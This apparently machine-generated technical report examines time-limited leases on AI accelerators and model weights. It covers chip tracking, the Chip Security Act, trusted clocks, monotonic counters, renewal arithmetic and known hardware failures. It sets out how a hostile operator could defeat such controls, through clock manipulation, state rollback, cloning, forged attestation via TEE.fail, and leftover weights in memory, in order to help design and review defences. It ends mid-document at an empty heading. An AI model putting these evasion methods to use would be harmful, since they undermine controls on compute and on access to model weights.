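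Fleet Intelligence doesn't enforce a lease, because it only reads data and can't change the server's settings or stop a chip. TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the software sends no data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. A neocloud that follows the rule will produce useful records, but a smuggler can leave the software off.

### What NVIDIA reportedly told Foster

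NVIDIA's announcement followed a dispute over whether tracking was possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said the opposite in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

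Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it, so the only source for his account is Foster himself, a sponsor of the bill. However, the H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's own product support his account. NVIDIA had already confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, though it would not say whether this could prevent smuggling.

The industry also objects to the cost. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals from the chip would be the cheapest permitted way to check locations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review. The same report calls this the hardest method to evade. Chip makers also worry about losing foreign customers who suspect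 that a tracked chip has a backdoor.

### The Chip Security Act

The law in dispute is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House from Foster, the Republican Bill Huizenga and others. It would not require delay tests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

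- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by an American company that it still controls all the chips
- signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves

An amendment the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require covered chips to have a location verification mechanism, using technology that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time. Chips would need the mechanism before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The one-year deadline is about twice as long as the 180 days Transformer had reported for the bill. The amendment would also leave the Commerce Department to decide what is feasible, a question on which the industry and the bill's sponsors disagree.

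The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chip makers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion, and that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards. By November, the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month as attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of NVIDIA under US criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling.

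In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package, and that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had consented. Congress had not yet passed the package, but has passed one every year for half a century. By Eastland's account, chips sent abroad would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply through audits alone.

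The Act would not create a lease. Infobae points out that it would let the authorities locate a chip but not switch it off if it had been diverted. A smuggler whose chips stopped reporting their location could expect an investigation, but the chips would keep working.

### Foster's proposal for chips that will not start

Foster had originally wanted enforcement as well. In 2025, he told Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*) that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, requiring operators of advanced processors to have licences and each processor to verify its licence before coming online. His party takes control of the House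 in January 2027, which may improve the bill's chances there.

Tracking could come sooner than enforcement. According to rebuilding.tech, delay tests can use functions already present on advanced chips, while some other mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure, so it recommends staggered deadlines. Foster's rule could begin with a firmware check like Petrie's, even though such a check is weak against a determined smuggler.

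The details of the rule would also determine whether it amounted to a lease. If a chip checks its licence only when it starts, its owner can avoid renewing by leaving it on, as with NVIDIA's one-time key release. A chip smuggled after installation would normally lose power in transit and have to pass the check again. But a chip that stayed in Malaysia could keep running for months after its owner lost the right to use it, unless the licence also had a limited term.

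## Setting the length of a lease and measuring it

A time-limited lease only works if the enforcement point can detect when the lease has expired, but the holder controls the power and network connection of the machine that contains it. The enforcement point can read a clock, count the work it has allowed, or request a fresh reply from the issuer, and a hostile operator can cheat each method in a different way. The issuer also has to choose a length for the lease, since a shorter one stops a holder sooner after the issuer refuses renewal but also stops honest holders sooner when the issuer's servers fail.

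### Clocks

An enforcement point with a trusted clock can apply a lease that ends at a set time, such as noon on Friday. A processor can't supply the date by itself. Its hardware counter only records the ticks since the machine was switched on, according to *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks. Software calculates the date from this count, the tick rate and a time it gets over the network.

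The operator can interfere with both the time messages a machine receives and the tick rate of its own clock. If he holds back a time message for an hour, the clock of a machine that trusts the message will be an hour behind. A signature doesn't prevent this, because it proves who sent the time but not how long the message took to arrive. The tick rate is harder to change, but Nasrullah and Anwar note that someone with physical access can alter it by pointing a laser at the quartz crystal that produces the ticks.

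A TEE protects memory but not necessarily the clock. Intel's SGX is an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, called an *enclave*, instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel deprecated SGX's trusted time function in 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). An enclave can instead read the time from a TPM, a separate security chip, but the chip's owner can set its clock to run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a 24-hour lease would last 24 / 0.675 = 35.6 hours.

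In Triad, the protocol that Bettinger and colleagues analysed, a group of enclaves keeps time together and consults a remote time server when none of them has a reliable time. Each enclave measures its tick rate by requesting a reply after a set wait and counting ticks until the reply arrives. In the attack, the operator further delays only the replies for which the enclave requested a long wait. The enclave then counts too many ticks per second, so its clock runs slow. In one test, a compromised enclave counted 3.19 billion ticks as one second when the true figure was 2.9 billion, and its clock lost 93 milliseconds every second. A 24-hour lease on that machine would last about two and a half hours too long.

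Triad's enclaves also adopt the fastest clock in the group, so one compromised machine can push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far ahead. An attacker could use this to end other customers' leases early.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement. An enclave measures its tick rate over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so that small delays matter less. Whenever the operating system interrupts it, and otherwise every 1.5 seconds in the tests, the enclave stops giving out the time until enough other enclaves agree with its clock. It never copies another enclave's clock. Without attacks, clocks on separate machines stayed within 1 millisecond of the correct time. When the researchers slowed one enclave's clock and made it jump forward to hide the loss, its error stayed within 0.13 milliseconds, but it could give the time for only 60 per cent of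 the test.

That protection works only if honest operators run more than half of the machines in the group. A bank that hosts a leased model may run all of them, so the issuer would need to put its own machines nearby.

Newer TEEs offer a simpler answer. According to Bettinger and colleagues, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, also protect the tick counter from the host's software. If the host shifts the counter while a TDX machine is paused, the processor reports an error when the machine tries to resume. Developers can use these TEEs for the kind of confidential virtual machine in NVIDIA's architecture, although this requires more software to be free of flaws than a single enclave does. A protected counter doesn't give the date, but a lease that lasts a set number of hours doesn't need it.

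### Counting work

A work counter measures how much a chip has done since its last licence, but not how long that took. Petrie's example licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles lasts just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second, but about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion. A counter of operations does not advance while the chip is idle, so idle time can make a licence for a fixed number of operations last far longer.

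What a lease counts affects which uses exhaust it first. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions counting memory transfers instead of operations. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas a model writing text for a few users spends much of its time fetching its weights from memory. A limit on transfers would therefore restrict this kind of text generation more than a limit on arithmetic would.

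An owner might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signals, or find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison between the meter and the allowance. Petrie suggests taking several readings and throwing away the rest of the licence if they disagree. He also suggests tying the comparison to operations the chip must perform often.

### Fresh replies from the issuer

A nonce proves that the issuer replied after the device sent its request. The device needs a good source of random numbers and a way to exchange messages with the issuer at each renewal. The nonce doesn't show how much time has passed since the reply, so the enforcement point also needs a clock or a work counter to end the term.

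The operator can exploit that gap by holding on to a signed reply. Suppose a server requests a 24-hour lease on Monday at 9:00, and the operator delivers the reply a week later. If the term starts on delivery, he still gets a full day of use, even if the issuer has since decided to refuse him.

The enforcement point can prevent this by starting the term when it generates the nonce, so that delaying the reply shortens the operator's usable time. A reply that arrives at 11:00 on Monday still gives a lease only until 9:00 on Tuesday, and a lease that arrives a week late has already expired. A server with a protected tick counter can measure the term this way without knowing the date, so a nonce combined with such a counter is a good choice for leases on model weights.

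A chip that counts only operations can't detect that a reply is a week old. It could discard any nonce that went unanswered for a set number of clock cycles, but then it would need to count cycles too.

### Restoring an old state

If the enforcement point saves the remaining term to disk, the operator can copy the disk while 23 hours are left, let the machine run for most of a day, switch it off and put the old copy back. This is a *state rollback*, which reuses the machine's own old records rather than an old message from the issuer, as a replay does. Encryption and signatures don't prevent a rollback, because the records were genuine when the machine wrote them.

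*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker makes some guesses, crashes the machine, restores the disk to its state before the guesses and starts again. A running program can detect a change to its disk by comparing the disk with a record in memory. A crash erases that record, so the program can't tell an attack from a power failure.

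One defence is a *monotonic counter*, a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The program raises the counter each time it saves its state, and writes the new value into the saved copy. When the program restarts, it compares this value with the counter, and if they differ, the saved copy is old.

*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidential virtual machines have no counter of this kind. They could use one from SGX, but each update takes 60 to 250 milliseconds, and heavy use wears the counter out within days, which rules it out for a busy database. A lease that updated the counter only at renewal might do so twice a day, so the delay and wear would matter much less.

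One-way fuses are more restrictive, because each renewal uses one up. Petrie allows 2,000 one-way bits for a version of his off-switch that takes daily licences for five years. Hourly licences would need about 44,000 over the same period.

CVM-Store keeps the counter on a trusted machine elsewhere and groups changes into periods called *epochs*. After a crash, the operator can roll the storage back to the last epoch the trusted machine confirmed, but no further. Sommer and colleagues report intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds between counter updates.

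For a lease, the epoch determines how much used time the operator can regain by crashing the machine. If the epoch is under a second, the operator gains less than a second and then has to wait for the model to reload. With a one-hour epoch, the operator could run the model for 59 minutes, crash the machine and do it again. Petrie's firmware licence avoids this by deducting the whole allowance in advance.

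The other defence is to save nothing, as in Petrie's off-switches. A server could likewise keep its lease only in protected memory and request another, with a new nonce, after every restart. An old disk is then useless to the operator, but a machine that restarts while the issuer is unreachable can't resume work.

Chu and colleagues built a system that copies disk writes to other machines so that it can recover from a rollback as well as detect it. It slowed most of their tests by no more than 19 per cent. A lease doesn't need recovery, because an enforcement point that finds an old record can refuse to run.

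Cloud operators also move running programs between servers, but a hardware counter stays on the old server. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) has the program carry its old count and add it to the new server's counter. If the old count doesn't load correctly, the program stops. For a leased model, treating the move as a restart would be simpler, especially since the issuer may want to check the new server anyway.

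### Two copies on one lease

Suppose a bank leases a model for one server and starts two copies of the approved software. Both pass attestation because they are the same program, and a monotonic counter may not catch them because neither uses an old state. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) reports that 14 applications, roughly 20 per cent of those it examined, were vulnerable to such *cloning*. Developers had generally paid more attention to rollback, the reuse of an old state. Keyfort, a system for small devices described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), has defences against both.

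In *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) use leases to allow only one copy of a program to run at a time. A lease service records which copy holds the lease and when it ends. Code inside the enclave checks the lease about once a second, and also before the program does anything others could see, such as sending a reply. If another copy has taken over the lease, the old copy shuts down before sending its reply. These leases typically last a few seconds.

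A holder that stops responding is harder to deal with, because the service can't tell a crashed copy from one that the operator has paused. The service therefore waits for the lease to end, and then a little longer. If every clock is within *ε* of the true time, two clocks can differ by 2*ε*, and the old copy may not check its lease again for a period *P*. The service can safely give the lease to a new copy at

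end of old lease + 2*ε* + *P*

With clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds and a check every second, the extra wait is 1.01 seconds.

An operator could also try to roll back or clone the service's own database, so Fernandez and colleagues protected it with monotonic counters, which took about 40 milliseconds per update. They used a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events, to test the rule that prevents two copies of the database from being in charge on the same machine. The checker searched about 450 million states and found no violation.

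Full protection reduced the speed of the lease database by 43 to 49 per cent. It slowed MariaDB, an ordinary database program running under a lease, by less than 12 per cent. Fernandez and colleagues did not test a model server, which may slow down even less because it writes to disk far less than a database does. Their design assumes a clock of known accuracy, but the paper omits the clock's details.

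*T-Lease* (2021), an earlier system, measured time inside the enclave and added at most 5 per cent overhead in most cases. However, it depended on TSX, a processor feature that Intel has since deprecated.

### How long a refused holder can run

Let *T* be the term, and suppose the holder asks for a new lease after using a fraction *r* of the current one. The holder may also have *s* spare leases. Each new lease replaces the rest of the old one.

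The worst time for an issuer to discover misuse is just after granting a lease. The holder then has a full term left, and another for each spare:

longest run after a refusal = *T*(1 + *s*)

The worst time for an honest holder to lose contact with the issuer is just before asking for renewal. Without spares, it can keep going for

outage always survived = (1 − *r*)*T*

With a 24-hour lease, renewal at the halfway point and no spares, a holder can run for up to 24 hours after the issuer decides to refuse renewal, and an honest holder can keep running through any outage of up to 12 hours. If the issuer decides to refuse at a random moment, the holder has 18 hours left on average. Each spare adds 24 hours to each of these three times.

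The enforcement point can't distinguish a refusal from an outage. The issuer could send a signed refusal, but the operator would not pass it on. Any lease that survives a 12-hour outage must therefore also let a refused holder run for at least 12 hours.

With more frequent renewal, a shorter lease can survive the same outage. A 24-hour lease renewed every 12 hours survives a 12-hour outage, but a refused holder can have up to 24 hours left. A lease of 13 hours 20 minutes, renewed every 80 minutes, also survives a 12-hour outage, and a refused holder has at most 13 hours 20 minutes left. The holder has to renew 18 times a day instead of twice.

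If a new lease instead adds to the old one, as in Petrie's off-switches, a holder who renews a 24-hour lease with 12 hours left then has 36 hours. If the issuer lets the holder keep renewing every 12 hours, the time remaining grows by 12 hours with each renewal. After 30 days, the holder has 31 days left.

The issuer could limit each chip to one licence a day, but a chip that was idle half the time would still build up a reserve. It is safer to set a maximum allowance in the hardware, or to make each new lease replace the old one.

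### How much computing a term allows

Suppose a refused holder has 10,000 chips, and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed for the arithmetic commonly used in training. In 24 hours, they can do

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations

The following figures assume renewal at the halfway point, no spares, and new leases that replace old ones:

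| Term | Longest run after a refusal | Outage always survived | Operations in the longest run | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.4 × 10²² | 48 a day |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2 a day |
| 1 week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 a week |

According to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the European Commission treats 10²³ training operations as one sign of a general-purpose model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵. The 10,000 chips would reach 10²³ in about seven hours, so a refused holder could train a small general-purpose model from scratch on a 24-hour lease but not on a one-hour lease. Reaching 10²⁵ would take 29 days, longer than any term in the table.

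However, a holder may be close to finishing when the refusal comes. The last 5 per cent of a 10²⁵ training run would take about 35 hours on these chips. A 24-hour lease would end too soon, but a holder who had added leases together to get 36 hours could finish the model.

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token (a word or part of a word). One hour's allowance would therefore cover at most about 70 billion tokens, so even a one-hour lease would leave time for a great deal of harm.

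Shortening the term also does little good if the issuer is slow to notice misuse. An issuer that takes two weeks to discover a problem and uses 24-hour leases allows up to 15 days of misuse. With one-hour leases, the maximum falls only to 14 days and one hour. The money spent on shortening leases might be better spent on finding misuse sooner.

### Stockpiled leases

The number of spare leases can matter more than the length of each one. An owner with one of Petrie's example licences in use and four spares could run a chip for 34 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip that it has used its existing ones.

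An air-gapped site may legitimately need spare licences. If someone delivers licences once a month, the site needs at least 30 days' worth at a time, or five of the 6.8-day licences. The issuer can make each licence shorter, but the site will then need more of them, and a site that is refused new licences can still run until it has used up its last delivery.

Owners will sometimes say they have lost a licence. With the firmware design, the issuer can safely sign a replacement with the same licence ID, because the chip will accept only one of the two.

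Licences tied to a nonce are harder to collect in advance, since the issuer can't answer a request that the device hasn't made. The device must still limit how many requests it has open. If it produced 100 nonces at once and accepted the replies whenever they arrived, the owner could store 100 leases for later use.

### The cost of frequent renewal

With 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences a day for each block, the issuer would have to produce

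10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 / 86,400 ≈ 230,000 signatures a second

This is the load for a 24-hour lease renewed at the halfway point. A one-hour lease would need 5.6 million signatures a second, and a one-week lease about 33,000.

Petrie miscounts the licences in a footnote on the chance of a repeated nonce. He multiplies 10³ blocks per chip by 10⁶ chips, two licences a day and five years of 365 days, and gives a total of 36 × 10¹², but the product is 3.65 × 10¹². His total is right for 10⁴ blocks per chip, the number he uses to estimate how much of the chip the blocks would cover. The chance of a repeated nonce is negligible either way, but the signing load is ten times higher with 10⁴ blocks than with 10³.

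The issuer could reduce the load by signing once per chip. The chip's controller would use a hash tree to combine the nonces from all the blocks into one hash, and the issuer would sign only that hash. A million chips would then need about 23 signatures a second. Each block would need more circuitry, because it would have to calculate about 14 more hashes to confirm that the signature covered its own nonce.

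### When the issuer is unavailable

Petrie advises that licences should last for days, which gives an issuer time to repair a failure. If the failure lasts too long, the chips stop at different times. Suppose many chips have 24-hour leases and renew them halfway through, at times spread evenly over the day. An outage of 12 hours stops none of them. After 15 hours a quarter have stopped, after 18 hours half, and after 24 hours all of them.

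Recovery can then take as long as the original margin of safety. When the issuer comes back, all 10 billion blocks need a licence at once. At 230,000 signatures a second, which is just enough for normal days, issuing them would take another 12 hours. The issuer would need a good deal of spare capacity to recover faster, and it would have to decide whose chips to restart first.

The broadest experience with expiring credentials comes from web certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. In 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. An administrator can renew a certificate by hand once a year, but someone with hundreds of sites and 47-day certificates needs software to do it. Let's Encrypt,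 a large non-profit issuer, already relies on automatic renewal. It has long issued 90-day certificates and advised sites to renew them with 30 days left, so a site's certificate stays valid even if renewal is unavailable for up to 30 days.

Expiry can cause an outage even when the issuer is working normally. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. Frequent automatic renewal makes such mistakes easier to catch. If a machine renews twice a day, its operator will learn within hours that renewal has broken, and still have time to fix it. With a one-year certificate, the fault can stay hidden until the certificate expires.

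Problems with a chip lease are harder to work around than problems with a web certificate, however. A website can switch to another issuer, and visitors can often click past the browser's warning, but a chip that accepts only one issuer's signature offers neither option.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests letting chips without a licence perform a basic set of safe actions. During an outage, a hospital might be able to keep running a small diagnostic model, although it couldn't train a new one. A holder the issuer had refused could do the same, so the basic set should contain only work that the issuer would let anyone do indefinitely.

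## Where leases on accelerators are known to fail

A lease fails if the holder's machine does not behave as the issuer assumed. In the most serious known case, from October 2025, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to show that a signed attestation report from a fully updated server can be false. Other weaknesses are still theoretical, often because they concern chips that nobody has built. For each assumption, a reviewer can ask what evidence there is against it and what would restore it.

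### Work that continues after the lease ends

When a developer leases a model, the timer usually runs in software on the CPU while the GPU does the calculations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100, describes how software on the CPU queues commands for the GPU, which carries them out and signals completion later. If the timer only stops new commands, the GPU will still finish those already in the queue.

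The overrun can be long if the software checks the lease only when a job starts. A three-week training run that begins one minute before the lease expires would continue for almost three weeks without authorisation. To prevent this, the software has to check during the job as well. If it checks every *P* seconds, the longest piece of work it cannot interrupt takes *J* seconds, and erasing the weights takes *E* seconds, then

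longest overrun = *P* + *J* + *E*

A language model calculates each token in a separate pass. If the server checks every second, each pass takes 0.05 seconds and erasure takes half a second, the overrun is at most 1.55 seconds. If the same server sends the GPU hour-long batches that can't be interrupted, the overrun can exceed an hour, and checking ten times as often would shorten it by less than a second. A reviewer should therefore find out the length of the longest uninterruptible job, *J*, before discussing the time between checks, *P*.

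Training also proceeds in steps, so the software can check the lease between them. An abrupt stop loses the work done since the model was last saved, which might be half an hour's worth. The issuer could allow a few minutes for a final save, provided the software encrypts the saved copy with a key that the holder can't use without a new lease.

The operator can also suspend the virtual machine that contains the timer. The software should therefore keep the GPU's queue short and, as in Fernandez and colleagues' system, check the lease before it sends any answer.

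Petrie's embedded off-switches would not have this gap, because a block stops when its allowance runs out, even in the middle of a job.

To test a system, the reviewer can start the longest permitted job just before the lease ends and block the renewal. The time the GPU stops computing matters as much as the time of the last answer.

### Weights left in memory

A GPU can only calculate with unencrypted weights. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 keeps them unencrypted in its memory, behind hardware barriers that prevent the rest of the machine from reading them. When a program frees that memory, the weights stay there until something overwrites them.

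Several chip makers have failed to clear memory between programs. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's fast local memory. On one AMD graphics card, each question put to a small language model leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the answer. GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had the same flaw, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find it in NVIDIA's. Apple fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm and Imagination issued fixes, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory between programs.

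To erase an H100's memory in confidential mode, the driver sends signed commands to a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signatures, overwrites the memory with zeros one section at a time and signals when it has finished. Gu and colleagues found that nothing protects this final signal, so an operator who controls the host could tamper with it. A developer who accepts the signal as proof of erasure is therefore trusting the operator. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. Newer drivers have two keys just for erasure but use only one, and the signal is still unprotected.

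A full GPU reset gives better assurance. Drawing on NVIDIA's patents, Gu and colleagues describe a reset that deletes the encryption keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the machine can reach it. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confirms that the keys disappear when the GPU resets or the virtual machine shuts down. Neither happens automatically when a lease ends, so the approved software has to start the reset or shutdown. For a model spread over eight GPUs, the software must reset all eight, shut down the virtual machine to clear its CPU memory, and delete any copy on disk.

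Erasing an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory by overwriting it would take about 24 milliseconds at the full speed of about 3.35 terabytes a second, though the security processor may write more slowly.

A reviewer can load a dummy model filled with a recognisable pattern, let its lease lapse, start a new virtual machine on the same GPUs and search their memory for the pattern. If the search finds nothing, an ordinary software leak is unlikely, but someone who can examine the memory chips in a laboratory might still recover the data.

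### Forged attestation

Key release assumes that only genuine, protected hardware can sign a good attestation report. The TEE.fail attack showed that this is false for current server processors. In a conference summary of the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they observed the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and recovered the key that authorises its attestation reports. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which marks it as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a valid report for any machine, even an unprotected one, and so obtain a leased model's key.

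Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret from a protected program without forging a report. Better protection for the signing key would therefore not be enough.

Chuang and colleagues built such equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon servers and AMD's Zen 5 processors, where they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list. Two other attacks from 2025, Wiretap and Battering RAM, affected only older machines.

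All these processors use deterministic memory encryption. The same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who sees the ciphertext can tell when data repeats. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers used a stronger method but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave it up to protect as much as a terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix this weakness on existing processors with an update, so a fully patched server is still vulnerable.

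Intel and AMD both reply that attacks by someone with physical access are out of scope, meaning they never promised to resist them. AMD states this position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation.

This exclusion makes sense for a typical cloud customer, who worries mostly about hackers and other customers and whose provider has guards and locked doors. But it leaves out the main adversary of a lease. A bank that runs a leased model in its own data centre owns the building, employs the technicians, and can open the server whenever it likes.

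NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and they list protection against devices that spy on memory traffic among NVIDIA's goals. But they leave protecting data in the CPU's memory to the CPU makers, who exclude such attacks. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) quotes NVIDIA as replying that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. TDX is one of the protections that TEE.fail had broken.

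New processors with randomised memory encryption would remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploits, but Intel told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks on memory would add significantly to the cost of a server. In the meantime, a developer can restrict keys to specific CPUs that it knows are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks are introducing lists of approved CPUs, or checks that a machine belongs to a trusted cloud.

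A list would identify the bank's server but wouldn't stop the bank from opening it. The developer would also need seals, cameras or inspections, or have to house the server in a data centre run by a host that both sides trust. Even then, Goodin notes, a government could order the host to carry out the attack. The reviewer should find out who can open the server and who would know if it were opened.

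### GPU reports from another computer

Developers also rely on a separate report from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues ran a workload without any hardware protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by using a GPU report from a different computer. They did not need to extract the GPU's identity key. Goodin explains that reports from NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 chips are not tied to a particular virtual machine. The CPU and GPU reports can therefore both be genuine even when the two processors are in different computers.

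Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, a service that checks CPU and GPU reports for customers, describes collecting independent evidence from the two processors. A fresh nonce in both reports proves that they are recent, but not that they come from the same machine.

One remedy would be for both reports to include a value that identifies the encrypted connection between this virtual machine and this GPU. This remedy would work only if the CPU's attestation is sound, because an operator who had extracted the CPU's signing key could put any value in the CPU's report.

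NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, supports TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine bring a GPU directly into its protected area if the CPU also supports it. But Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used the older method of transferring data on both generations. Linux received initial support for parts of the new method in February 2026. A reviewer should therefore ask which method a Blackwell server uses.

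### Connections between GPUs

GPUs that run a large model together exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper does not encrypt this traffic, and NVIDIA protects it by assigning all eight GPUs in a server to one customer. Blackwell encrypts it, so the weights are protected between GPUs as well as on the way from the CPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

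*The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested the newer B300, reports that the attestation evidence still doesn't cover the program that manages the switches between GPUs, its settings or the routes it sets up. A customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the connections appear healthy, but the host continues to manage the switches and can divide a server's GPUs among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight.

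Nobody has shown that misdirected traffic leaks a model's weights, and encryption should make such traffic unreadable. NVIDIA could close the gap by including the switch software and routes in its attestation. Until then, a cautious issuer could require the operator to reserve all eight GPUs for a leased model, so that no other customer shares the switches.

### Flawed firmware

Approved firmware can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies from 2022 to 2026 that found security problems in AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines. These problems also expose a GPU, because the virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU does and has the privileges to configure the GPU.

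Short leases help when the maker has released a fix, because the issuer can soon cut off any machine that hasn't installed it. They don't help with TEE.fail, because there is no update for it.

The GPU's firmware is harder to assess because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations through which the host can reach the H100's controls. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not fully documented them. Gu and colleagues also warn that a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of the driver's commands to the GPU. That could matter for a lease, since one of those commands might start an erasure. These findings suggest where to investigate, but they are not an attack that steals a model.

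A manufacturer can also defeat its own restriction by mistake. NVIDIA sold the RTX 3060 graphics card with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, a restriction that Petrie compared to a firmware licence. In March 2021, within weeks of the launch, NVIDIA published a test driver that removed the limit. Checking the driver's signature would not have prevented this, because the driver came from NVIDIA.

A chip licence could fail in the same way if the manufacturer released signed test firmware without the licence check. Blocking that firmware would require an update that raises the chip's minimum firmware version, and owners who wanted to avoid the licence would refuse the update. A reviewer should ask for a list of every signed firmware version that lacks the check, including those for factory tests and repairs, and try to install each one on a production chip.

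### Meters that undercount

A licence for a fixed amount of work needs a meter that records all the work. No AI chip is known to have a meter built for licensing, so the following weaknesses are conjectures based on existing hardware.

Reusing a chip's performance counters as the meter costs little, but it is weak against a hostile owner and conflicts with leasing a model on the same chip. NVIDIA disables the counters in full confidential mode because their readings can reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption and leaves the counters available, but a model developer who wants to protect its weights should refuse to release a key to a GPU in that mode. An issuer that wants to meter a confidential workload therefore needs a counter that only the enforcement point can read.

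A meter that counts clock cycles can undercount work without any tampering. An H100 does about twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Blackwell can also use 4-bit numbers, which doubles the rate again. These operations are less precise and therefore less useful, but they are good enough to run many models. A regulator that calculated its licences from 16-bit speeds would allow more work than it intended.

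The counter must also be large enough. At 2 billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter returns to zero after 2.1 seconds, and a 64-bit counter after about 290 years. Petrie's example allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles needs at least 50 bits. A reviewer can check a meter by running programs with a known amount of work in every number format the chip supports, then loading the largest permitted allowance twice and seeing whether the total is right.

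Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, proposes checking the calculation itself. The AI chip would send a secure processor a short mathematical proof that it has done the promised work, such as classifying images. This could expose a chip that reports one job while doing another. Her group had not yet demonstrated the scheme in May 2025. She also warns that physical attacks can extract information even from a chip that computes on encrypted data. Suitable cryptography can stop some of these attacks, but it has drawbacks.

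### Computing paths without a check

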